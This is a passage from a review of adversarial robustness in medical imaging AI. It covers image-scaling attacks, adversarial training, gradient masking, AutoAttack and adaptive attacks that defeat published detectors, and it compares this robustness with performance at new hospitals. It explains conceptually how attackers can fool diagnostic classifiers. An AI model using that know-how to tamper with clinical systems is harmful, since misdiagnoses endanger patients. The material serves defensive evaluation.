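Processing still makes an attack harder. The attacker has to learn or guess more about the hospital's software and may need a larger perturbation, which a person is more likely to see. But testing only attacks designed without accounting for the processing doesn't show that a system is robust.

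### How downscaling can help an attacker

Resizing can also create a weakness that the network alone doesn't have. Some fast methods of shrinking an image read only a few of its pixels. If software reduces an X-ray from 2,048 × 2,048 pixels to 224 × 224 by copying one original pixel for each new one, it uses about 1.2% of the original. Someone who controls those pixels can choose the entire image the model receives, while the radiologist still sees the patient's real X-ray in the other 98.8%.

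*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces these attacks to resizing methods that use some pixels more than others. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the model's input size, but nothing else about the network. Adversarial training would not help, because the network receives a normal-looking image of something else and classifies it correctly. These attacks can also hide poisoned images in training data, since a person who checks them at full size sees nothing wrong.

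Unlike most adversarial attacks, this one has a remedy that takes little computation. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each region, so a few altered ones have little influence. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths an image before shrinking it, completely stopped the attack tested and slowed processing by about 2%. Only some common software was vulnerable by default. A vendor can check which scaling method its product uses, and a hospital can ask to see the downscaled image that the model receives.

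## Does robustness to PGD carry over to other attacks?

A vendor can stop image-scaling attacks by changing the software around the network, but making the network itself resist small perturbations is harder. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples generated during training. They mostly use PGD both to generate these examples and to test the finished model, but an attacker can use a different attack.

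### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small across the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done as much damage to each image as the budget allows. As a formula, this is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ: E_(x,y) [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

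Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and E for the average over the training set. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers use PGD to approximate the solution.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained networks this way on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT slices of lung tumours. They used ten PGD steps and an ε of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255. For each batch of images, the training program computes a new attack against the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This adds ten gradient calculations per batch, so training takes several times as long.

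A short calculation shows why this helps, and why it costs accuracy. When ε is small, the loss changes almost linearly with the pixels, and the worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. The inner maximum is then approximately:

L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The second term adds up the size of the gradient at every pixel. Adversarial training therefore penalises a network for being slightly sensitive to many pixels, which is what allows tiny changes to add up. The penalty is the same when this sensitivity is useful, such as when a faint texture helps identify a type of tissue. On the five sets of medical images that Mouton and colleagues tested, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked images by between 2 and 12 percentage points. For OCT scans of the retina, accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60%.

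Mouton and colleagues used TRADES, a version of adversarial training that makes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness explicit. One part of its loss function rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the other penalises any difference between the model's outputs for an image and its attacked version. Developers choose how much weight to give the second part.

### What one robust accuracy figure covers

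Robust accuracy is measured with one attack on one set of images within one perturbation budget, so it is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

Whether robustness carries over also depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The budgets in most medical studies limit the change to each pixel separately. The Euclidean norm is instead the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) appears to use this norm, with a budget of 2 for chest X-rays of 225 × 225 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could use the whole budget by changing every pixel by about 2.3/255, or by turning four black pixels white. A per-pixel budget of 2.3/255 allows the first attack but not the second.

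Some papers report robustness figures without even giving the perturbation budget. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* reports that adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks on a skin cancer model by 58% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 12%. Without the budget, a reader can't tell how large a perturbation the model withstood.

### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

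PGD can fail because a model is robust or because its gradients are misleading. Suppose a two-class model gives a diseased X-ray a logit of 40. The probability of disease is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁴⁰), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. This makes the gradient of the loss zero at every pixel, so PGD has no direction to follow. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the model's logits by a large number. No diagnosis would change, and the harmful perturbations would still exist, but robust accuracy under PGD would rise.

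Researchers call this gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes several ways a defence can cause it. A step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, breaks the gradient calculation. Random changes to the image or network make each gradient different from the last. Many rounds of image processing can make the gradient vanish or become enormous.

Gradient masking has been common even in carefully reviewed research. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team developed successful attacks on such defences.

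A black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one is a warning sign of masked gradients, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. Knowing the weights can only help an attacker, so the white-box attack must be missing perturbations that would fool the model. Accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget is also suspicious, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that a model can pass the usual checks and still have masked gradients.

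Training against a weak attack can also produce a model that resists little else. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case on small everyday photographs. A network trained with one-step FGSM at ε = 8/255 classified 84.89% of unaltered photographs correctly, but none after a stronger attack with the same budget. When training and testing both used half that budget, the same method gave a robust accuracy of 61.58%, so developers who tried only the smaller budget would not have seen the failure.

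### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

The stronger attack in that experiment was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses a loss based on the gaps between logits, which can still provide a gradient when the probabilities have rounded to 0 or 1. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's classification. The fourth, Square, tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

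Croce and Hein found models on which some of AutoAttack's four attacks failed badly, but at least one worked on every model. AutoAttack's settings are also fixed, so a developer can't make a model look more robust by choosing too few steps. Measured accuracy is usually lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one adversarially trained network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

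PGD can still be good enough for comparing models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured robustness with a combination of FGSM and PGD, then repeated the comparison with AutoAttack and reached the same conclusions for nearly every type of model and training. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect.

AutoAttack uses fixed settings, so it can miss a weakness specific to one defence. RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defended models, therefore lists the AutoAttack result beside the best estimate from any attack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed around a close study of the particular defence.

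### Chest X-ray models under PGD

Medical researchers were slow to adopt these standards. Of the 16 chest X-ray papers that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed, nine tested a single network architecture, and all 16 used a single dataset. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, such as PGD, but ran them with few steps and small budgets. Only two tested a strong defence, in both cases adversarial training. Five others tested defences that were weak or already broken.

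Ghamizi and colleagues then ran their own tests on networks that assign up to 18 disease labels to an X-ray. Six of the networks shared the DenseNet-121 architecture but were trained on different images. None had undergone adversarial training. The team attacked 5,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 25 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255.

The table shows how well each model's most probable label (top-1) or three most probable labels (top-3) matched the leading true labels.

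| Source of the model's training images | Top-1, attack made on the model itself | Top-1, attacks made on the other five models | Top-3, attack made on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 21.41% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 6.28% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 34.94% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 27.94% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 21.16% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest together | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 32.12% |

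The NIH model looks the most robust by top-1 accuracy, but three of the other five models match or beat it on top-3 accuracy, and RSNA's score is nearly identical. The choice of test images matters as much. The NIH model's top-1 accuracy was 34.38% on X-rays from CheXpert and 3.31% on X-rays from PadChest.

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of a 100% success rate for PGD are "far from true" and that some models are resilient, but their results give reasons to suspect that the attack was weak. When they raised the perturbation budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, top-3 accuracy fell from 34.56% to 13%, as expected, but top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. They suggest that 25 steps may be too few to search the larger space. The attack may also have optimized the wrong objective, since a loss that covers 18 labels can rise a great deal without changing the most probable label.

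A different version of PGD caused many errors that the standard attack had missed. It altered each X-ray to push the model towards labels that rarely occur with its original answer. In the NIH data, for example, infiltration often appears with atelectasis but seldom with a collapsed lung. This attack cut the NIH model's top-1 accuracy from 13.78% to as low as 2.69%. If the budget and the X-rays were the same in both tests, the attack fooled the model on at least four-fifths of the X-rays it had classified correctly under the standard attack. The targeted errors may also do more harm than confusing two diseases that often occur together, because the reported disease makes no clinical sense.

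The results for transferred attacks are harder to interpret. A model's accuracy barely depended on which other model Ghamizi and colleagues used to make the perturbations. Attacks may transfer almost perfectly between these networks, or the transferred perturbations may have had almost no effect. Top-1 accuracy on unaltered X-rays would show which explanation is right, but they don't report it. It may have been low, since an X-ray with no disease has no leading true label to match. The comparison by Curl and colleagues has a similar weakness.

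The CheXpert, RSNA and combined models were less accurate under every transferred attack than under the white-box attack. If the transferred attacks worked, this is the classic sign of misleading gradients. If they had no effect, the white-box attack made these three models slightly more accurate. Either way, the figures are poor evidence that any of the models is robust.

### Medical models trained against PGD

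Adversarial training substantially protects models against PGD. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues tested it on models that sort kidney cancers into three types from tissue images. With an ε of 0.0015, PGD cut the AUC of an ordinary ResNet from 0.960 to 0.429, but cut that of an adversarially trained ResNet only from 0.954 to 0.932.

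Stomach cancer was a harder task, and the protection was weaker. PGD reduced the ordinary model's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack to 0.595, which is better than chance but of little use to a pathologist. It also lowered the AUC on unattacked images to 0.754.

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training seems to depend partly on the amount of training data. Han and colleagues saw a significant drop in AUC on their MRI and CT datasets, which had a few thousand images each, and a smaller drop on 191,027 chest X-rays. They closed most of the remaining gap by using two sets of batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. During training, one set handled ordinary images and the other handled adversarial ones, while the rest of the network processed both.

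With both changes, the adversarially trained models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on most tasks. But they appear to get their accuracy from the layers for ordinary images and their robustness from the layers for adversarial ones. A hospital doesn't know in advance which images someone has altered, so it can't tell which layers to use for each image. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried the same technique, it added no robustness beyond normal adversarial training.

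In the work of Han and colleagues, adversarial training also produced more useful maps of the pixels that most affected each model's loss. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For chest X-rays, the average rating rose from 0.57 for the ordinary model to 2.20 with adversarial training and 2.69 with the separate layers. A vendor might therefore have reason to use the method even if it expected no attacks.

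### From PGD to attacks that follow other rules

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also measured how well training against PGD protects a model from other attacks. The table gives the share of 450 kidney images on which each attack succeeded, before and after adversarial training. BiT is a larger relative of ResNet. The first five attacks used an ε of 0.0015. AdvDrop removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. It has its own scale, and the table shows results for the highest setting.

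| Attack | ResNet | BiT | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50%; 7% | 46%; 20% | 14%; 4% |
| FGSM | 46%; 6% | 46%; 23% | 13%; 4% |
| Square | 24%; 2% | 16%; 8% | 3%; 1% |
| FAB | 44%; 7% | 56%; 39% | 12%; 4% |
| AutoAttack | 49%; 7% | 57%; 42% | 13%; 4% |
| AdvDrop | 56%; 76% | 70%; 52% | 45%; 64% |

For the ResNet and the vision transformer, protection against PGD carried over almost completely to the other attacks with the same budget. The models that Mouton and colleagues trained with PGD also held up well against AutoAttack. For BiT, however, AutoAttack succeeded on twice as many images as PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have missed about half of the vulnerable images.

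AdvDrop is an exception, because it succeeded more often on the ResNet and the vision transformer after adversarial training than before. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because AdvDrop oddly became less effective against the ordinary ResNet as the setting rose. But adversarial training didn't protect the ResNet at any setting. At the lowest setting, AdvDrop succeeded on 69% of images with or without the training.

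Protection also depended on how large a change the attacker could make. At an ε of 0.1, about 67 times the training value, PGD succeeded on 64% of images for the ordinary ResNet and 72% for the adversarially trained one. A change that large might well go unnoticed. A doctor who viewed three of the ResNet images at many noise strengths began to notice the noise at an ε of about 0.19, although one observer and three images are weak evidence for a threshold.

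Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend vision transformers for pathology because these networks were much more robust even without adversarial training. That advice holds only for very small perturbations. At an ε of 0.1, PGD succeeded on 61% of images against the vision transformer, almost as many as against the ResNet. The seven pathology encoders that a universal perturbation later disrupted were also all vision transformers. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* also cites attacks that exploit how these networks relate distant parts of an image.

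There is much less evidence about patches. There is little reason to expect PGD training with a small ε to protect against them, because a patch changes a few pixels by far more than ε. Han et al. and Martínez-Martínez et al. tested their models only with PGD, and Ghaffari Laleh et al. left physical attacks to future work.

Generative attacks are almost as poorly studied. Of the 16 papers that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed, one tested an adversarially trained model against a network that generates perturbations. Diffusion-based attacks redraw the whole X-ray and need not stay within a limit on pixel changes.

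### Detecting adversarial images

A hospital could keep its diagnostic model unchanged and add a second program that screens for altered images. This avoids the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, but the hospital has to decide what to do with the images the program flags.

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared the two approaches on cancer images. They built a test set from ordinary images and altered copies, using a close relative of PGD with an ε of 0.004, or about 1/255. The table gives the accuracy of the diagnosis on this mixture:

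| Defence | CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.58% | 50.18% | 50.00% |
| Detector | 75.63% | 76.43% | 74.07% |
| Adversarial training | 75.76% | 66.61% | 87.88% |
| Both | 77.59% | 70.36% | 79.99% |

Neither approach was consistently better, and combining them sometimes did worse than using one alone. The detectors' figures exclude the altered images they caught, which someone would still have to read. The detectors were also weaker on very small perturbations. Joel and colleagues consider this a limited problem because such perturbations cause fewer misdiagnoses.

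*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no training. It adds faint random noise to an image and runs the diagnostic model again. The noise should barely change the output for an ordinary image, but it should disrupt an adversarial perturbation and move the output back towards the correct diagnosis. On chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, the method caught an average of 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unaltered images. At that rate, a hospital that took 100,000 X-rays a year would have about 3,000 false alarms.

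They claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method, but they did not try to craft one. Their iterative attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which leaves the image barely across the model's decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker who kept going would probably get a more stable wrong answer. Another obvious way to attack this detector is expectation over transformation, which optimises a perturbation to keep working under random changes.

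Levy and colleagues did run adaptive tests, on five published defences for medical images. They kept the perturbations within the limits that each defence's developers had used. The table shows the accuracy of the defended system:

| Defence | Images | No attack | Developers' own test attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Detector with adversarial training | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
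| Detector with adversarial training | OCT scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Several networks voting, with adversarial training | CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Network that removes noise | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Network with extra protective layers | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |

The first detector looks for unusual activity inside the diagnostic network. Levy and colleagues defeated it by searching for perturbations that changed the diagnosis while keeping that activity normal. The results for the voting networks and the protective layers are less conclusive because the team could not get good accuracy from the original designs and used other networks instead.

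The noise-removing network is the most relevant case for realistic attackers. Its developers had claimed protection only against attackers without its weights, so Levy and colleagues attacked it using surrogate models with the same defence. Its accuracy still fell to 3%. An attacker may therefore need to know only what kind of defence a hospital uses, and could learn that from a vendor's marketing or a published paper.

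An attacker who doesn't know about a detector is in a weaker position. Without the diagnostic model's weights, they will usually need a larger perturbation, and Joel and colleagues detected larger perturbations most reliably. A detector could be worth having against such an attacker if the hospital has staff to investigate the false alarms.

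## Does robustness to PGD carry over to new scanners and hospitals?

The accuracy lost through adversarial training would be easier to accept if the training also helped with distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model was developed on and the images it is used on. Distribution shift can occur without an attacker at any hospital that installs a model developed elsewhere or replaces a scanner.

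### How ordinary variation differs from an attack

Scanner manufacturers use different detectors and sharpen images differently. Each hospital has its own protocols for things like X-ray exposure and CT slice thickness. A lower radiation dose makes a CT scan grainier. Pathology laboratories cut and stain tissue differently, so the same tumour can look pinker in one hospital and more purple in another. Patients also differ in age and in how ill they are.

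A PGD test and a test at a new hospital measure different things. Let P be the images and diagnoses at the hospitals where developers built the model f, and Q those at a new hospital:

robust accuracy = share of (x, y) from P where f(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

accuracy under shift = share of (x, y) from Q where f(x) = y

A high score on the robust accuracy test does not guarantee a high score on the shift test. The first involves a search for the worst small change to each image from the original hospitals, while the second uses unaltered images from a new hospital.

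A model can resist PGD and still fail at a new hospital because ordinary differences between images are often much larger than the attack budget ε. If a scanner produces 10% more contrast around mid-grey, a pixel at level 228 rises to 238. That change is five times a budget of 2/255, so training against attacks within that budget gives no assurance that the model will handle it. A model can also handle the random grain in a new scanner's images and still fail under attack, because the grain mostly cancels out across thousands of pixels, while an attack makes all the changes push the model's output the same way.

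A change in the mix of patients can make a model's alarms less reliable without altering any pixels. Suppose a model detects 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 90% of other X-rays. In a ward where half the patients have a collapsed lung, 90% of its alarms are correct, compared with only about 8% in a clinic where one patient in 100 has one.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes measuring probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model stays correct when an image is changed at random within a realistic range of noise, blur and similar faults. This measure reflects everyday use more closely than robust accuracy does. A model could be correct for 99.9% of such changes and still fail a PGD test, because one harmful change is enough to fail it.

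### Is scanner noise as harmful as an attack?

In their May 2026 audit, Gabriel and Yusuf argue that adversarial fragility may already be affecting hospitals without any attackers. They state that differences in scanner calibration, JPEG compression and network transmission change images by about as much as their chest X-ray attack at ε = 0.021, so clinical models "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone".

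They did not measure any of these differences. The two works they cite are a paper on detecting computer network intrusions and a survey of adversarial attacks on medical imaging. Their premise is still plausible for scanners and compression, which can easily change a pixel by 2%. It is less plausible for transmission, because networks normally deliver an exact copy of a file or report an error.

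The larger problem is the step from size to harm. The shuffling control by Bortsova and colleagues tests this step, because it keeps the size of every pixel change but not the arrangement. The table shows the target model's AUC under FGSM and under the shuffled version of the same perturbation:

| Images | No change | ε = 1% of range: FGSM; shuffled | ε = 2% of range: FGSM; shuffled | ε = 3% of range: FGSM; shuffled |
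|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.55; 0.75 | 0.51; 0.74 | 0.52; 0.72 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.86 | 0.44; 0.85 | 0.32; 0.79 | 0.33; 0.73 |
| Lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.56; 0.87 | 0.38; 0.87 | 0.33; 0.87 |

At 1% of the range, FGSM cut the chest X-ray AUC from 0.75 to 0.55, while the shuffled perturbation left it at 0.75. At 2%, close to the budget that Gabriel and Yusuf describe, the shuffled perturbation lowered the AUC by only 0.01. The effect depends mostly on which pixels go up and which go down. Bortsova and colleagues made these perturbations on surrogate models, so an attacker with the target's weights would probably have lowered the AUC even further relative to the shuffled noise.

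This control doesn't show that the models are safe from scanner differences. Shuffled noise looks like fine speckle, whereas a new scanner may brighten or blur whole regions. Changes that affect neighbouring pixels alike don't cancel out in the same way. To support their claim, Gabriel and Yusuf would have to apply real scanner and compression differences to unattacked X-rays and count the errors. Their audit doesn't include this comparison or one with random noise.

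Another of their results does hint at a weakness to ordinary image faults. When they slightly blurred the attacked X-rays to remove the perturbation, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 34.7%, about the same as guessing among the three diagnoses. Blur is common in clinical images. But they did not blur any unattacked X-rays, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from blur alone. They had also fine-tuned the model on only 600 X-rays, and a commercial product trained on far more might handle blur better.

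### How much accuracy do models lose at another hospital?

Tests on outside data give more direct evidence that models fail without an attacker. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a model trained on X-rays from Stanford. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.791 on other Stanford patients but 0.703 on patients in MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital. A second version scored 0.747 at Stanford and 0.739 in Boston, so choosing between the two by their Stanford results would have meant picking the worse one for Boston. Despite the paper's title, the second version was not trained on PGD images but against another network that competed with it during training.

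Developers have often skipped testing on outside data. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI, fewer than 6% of which included such validation.

Foundation models have not removed the problem in pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) introduced a Robustness Index, which looks at each tissue image's 50 nearest neighbours, the images that a model's encoder turns into the most similar lists of numbers. The index compares the influence of cancer type on these neighbours with that of the medical centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, which means that cancer type had more influence.

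*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study in which de Jong and colleagues tested ten models. For nine of them, the researchers could predict an image's medical centre from the model's output with 93% to 99% accuracy. The models tended to misclassify an image when it resembled images of a different tissue type from the same centre.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a later study in which Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models. The models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' outputs for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy from one centre to another, even when the team did both.

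PathoROB, the public test for this weakness, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Differences between the centres include surgical technique, laboratory protocol, stains and scanners. Models' rankings seem fairly stable across sets of tissue. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a new measure to compare 20 models on three benchmarks, and the rankings have a correlation of about 0.90.

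### Models that recognise the scanner

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because it has learned to recognise the machine instead of the disease. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and forms a picture from the resulting ultrasound. The study used images of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the leg arteries. The images came from two machines of the same model.

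Each machine left its own marks on the images, such as streaks from broken sensors. The researchers corrected the visible marks, but a network could still tell the two machines apart perfectly (AUC 1.0). Its AUC was still 0.98 when it saw only a 3 × 3 millimetre patch, about 1% of the image, at all the laser wavelengths.

The team then trained networks to detect the disease, varying how closely illness was linked to the machine in the training data. They measured this link with the phi coefficient φ, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when knowing the machine is enough to know the diagnosis. If each machine scanned the same number of people, and 75% of those on one machine were ill compared with 25% on the other, φ would be 0.5 or −0.5.

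A network trained with a link of that strength did well on test images with the same link or a stronger one. Its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened or reversed. The bias was already evident at a φ of 0.25, which would mean 62.5% and 37.5% in the same example. At the maximum φ, the network's predictions depended entirely on the machine. Its attention maps highlighted areas above the skin, where there is no tissue to diagnose.

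The machine was a useful shortcut for the networks because it was easier to recognise than the disease, for which they reached an AUC of only about 0.77. The same link might do less harm if the disease were easier to recognise. The two machines were also different versions of one model, and identical machines might be harder to tell apart. But Bender and colleagues note that earlier research found similar shortcuts in MRI and chest X-rays, which are much more established.

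Adversarial training would not necessarily prevent this. It discourages a model from using patterns that a change of ε can disrupt, but a bright streak from a broken sensor may be far too strong for such a change to disrupt. A model could therefore rely on the streak and still have high robust accuracy. Bender and colleagues balanced the training data so that each machine had similar shares of ill and healthy people. The resulting networks performed about equally well on both machines, although balancing meant discarding some images from an already small collection.

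### Testing with artificial faults

Images from several hospitals are hard to obtain, so researchers often imitate ordinary variation by corrupting existing images. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) provides corruptions for 12 datasets and nine types of imaging, with the corruptions selected to suit each type. MediMeta-C, introduced in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), applies seven kinds of corruption, including noise and uneven illumination, to higher-resolution images.

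The measured harm varies widely between studies. Using MedMNIST-C, Mouton and colleagues found that an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89% on tissue images and from 82.90% to 27.72% on retinal OCT scans. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the ZACH-ViT network's score fell only from 0.461 to 0.443 on images from the same tissue collection and from 0.597 to 0.559 on blood cells.

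The second study trained its networks on little data, so they had less accuracy to lose, and its corruptions may have been milder. Its networks still had trouble with adversarial attacks, which the paper calls "a distinct challenge" requiring separate methods. A good score on a corruption benchmark therefore depends partly on which faults its designers included, and may be a poor guide to how well a network resists attacks.

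### Models tested on both attacks and shift

The best evidence comes from studies that measured adversarial robustness and performance under distribution shift in the same models. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on artificially corrupted tissue images from 24.89% to 45.78% and on artificially corrupted OCT scans from 27.72% to 60.90%. The same networks also held up well against AutoAttack.

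A likely explanation is that noise, blur and compression destroy the faint patterns that ordinary networks rely on. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore those patterns, so losing them should reduce its accuracy less. But the benefit did not extend to pneumonia on chest X-rays, where the adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted images. Mouton and colleagues also note that they did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap with fewer resources. They did not test images from another hospital.

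Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained models to recognise Covid-19 and pneumonia on chest X-rays and lung ultrasound, then tested them with PGD and with altered contrast. In ultrasound, an operator can lower the contrast by pressing the probe too hard. Plain adversarial training gave some of the best results against PGD on both types of image, but the models remained sensitive to the change in contrast, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers).

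The team's own method trains on both adversarial and contrast-altered images, and penalises a model when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. On X-rays, it kept errors low under altered contrast and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of plain adversarial training against stronger attacks. However, the test used the same kind of contrast change as the training, so the result shows that developers can prepare a model for a shift they expect, which is easier than preparing it for an unfamiliar scanner.

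Only a test at a real hospital can settle whether adversarial training helps there. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to find cancer in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them at a fifth. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training at ε = 2/255, one using PGD images as extra training data and the other using TRADES:

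| Training | Original hospitals, no attack | New hospital, no attack | Original hospitals, AutoAttack | New hospital, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 90.5% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The ordinary network and the PGD-trained network each lost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy at the new hospital. The TRADES network lost 3.1 points but started from a lower accuracy. The ordinary network was still the most accurate at the new hospital, but its lead is uncertain because results there varied by about 2 points between training runs. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the PGD-trained network lost little accuracy because the difference between hospitals resembles a pixel perturbation. That explanation is hard to support because the ordinary network, which had no resistance to such perturbations, lost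 the same amount.

Adversarial robustness only partly carried over. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 22 points, so a hospital that relied on the developers' figure of 83.3% would have substantially overestimated its protection. Ghamizi and colleagues found that robust accuracy on chest X-rays also varied with the source of the images, but was not reliably higher on images from the training source. Under attack, their CheXpert-trained model correctly read only 0.88% of CheXpert X-rays, a smaller share than it did of NIH X-rays.

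Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness offers limited help. Alhamoud and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer gets a share p₁ of the votes, the runner-up gets p₂ and the noise has strength σ, then no perturbation with a Euclidean size below R can change the result:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

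Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and votes of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.32. The guarantee is that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong because the stain is unfamiliar. The share of images that were both correctly classified and protected fell at the new hospital, and the drop was about four times as large as in the team's experiment with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

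Han and colleagues found no clear advantage from adversarial training on chest X-rays either. They trained models on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on 22,433 from the NIH. Plain adversarial training gave a lower AUC than their version with separate normalisation layers, which only roughly matched the ordinary model. Alhamoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with everyday images. On all four photograph and drawing benchmarks they used, ordinary training gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image when there was no attack.

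Pathology encoders can also be robust to differences between hospitals and still be extremely vulnerable to attack. De Jong and colleagues ranked Virchow2 and UNI2-h as the two most robust to these differences. Yet the universal perturbation made with UNI2-h's weights caused classifiers built on either encoder to misclassify most tissue images.

Web searches in December 2026 found no study that reports a correlation between PGD robustness and accuracy across hospitals for a large set of medical models. Alhamoud and colleagues tested three training methods, too few for a meaningful correlation, but the networks that best resisted attack were the least accurate on unattacked images from the new hospital. Mouton and colleagues mostly found the opposite relationship, but they tested artificial corruptions of images only 32 pixels wide.

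## How should a clinical model be tested against realistic attacks?

A PGD score covers only one kind of attacker and poorly predicts how a model will perform at a new hospital. A more useful test would start from what a particular attacker could do to a particular product. Regulators in the United States and Europe expect developers to consider such attackers, but as of December 2026 they have not specified which attacks to run or what score is good enough.

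### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the security evidence that manufacturers should submit before selling a device in the United States. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law behind the guidance, is binding, though the guidance itself is not. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a USB port as a way to connect, so most imaging AI probably qualifies. Makers of these devices must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and a software bill of materials.

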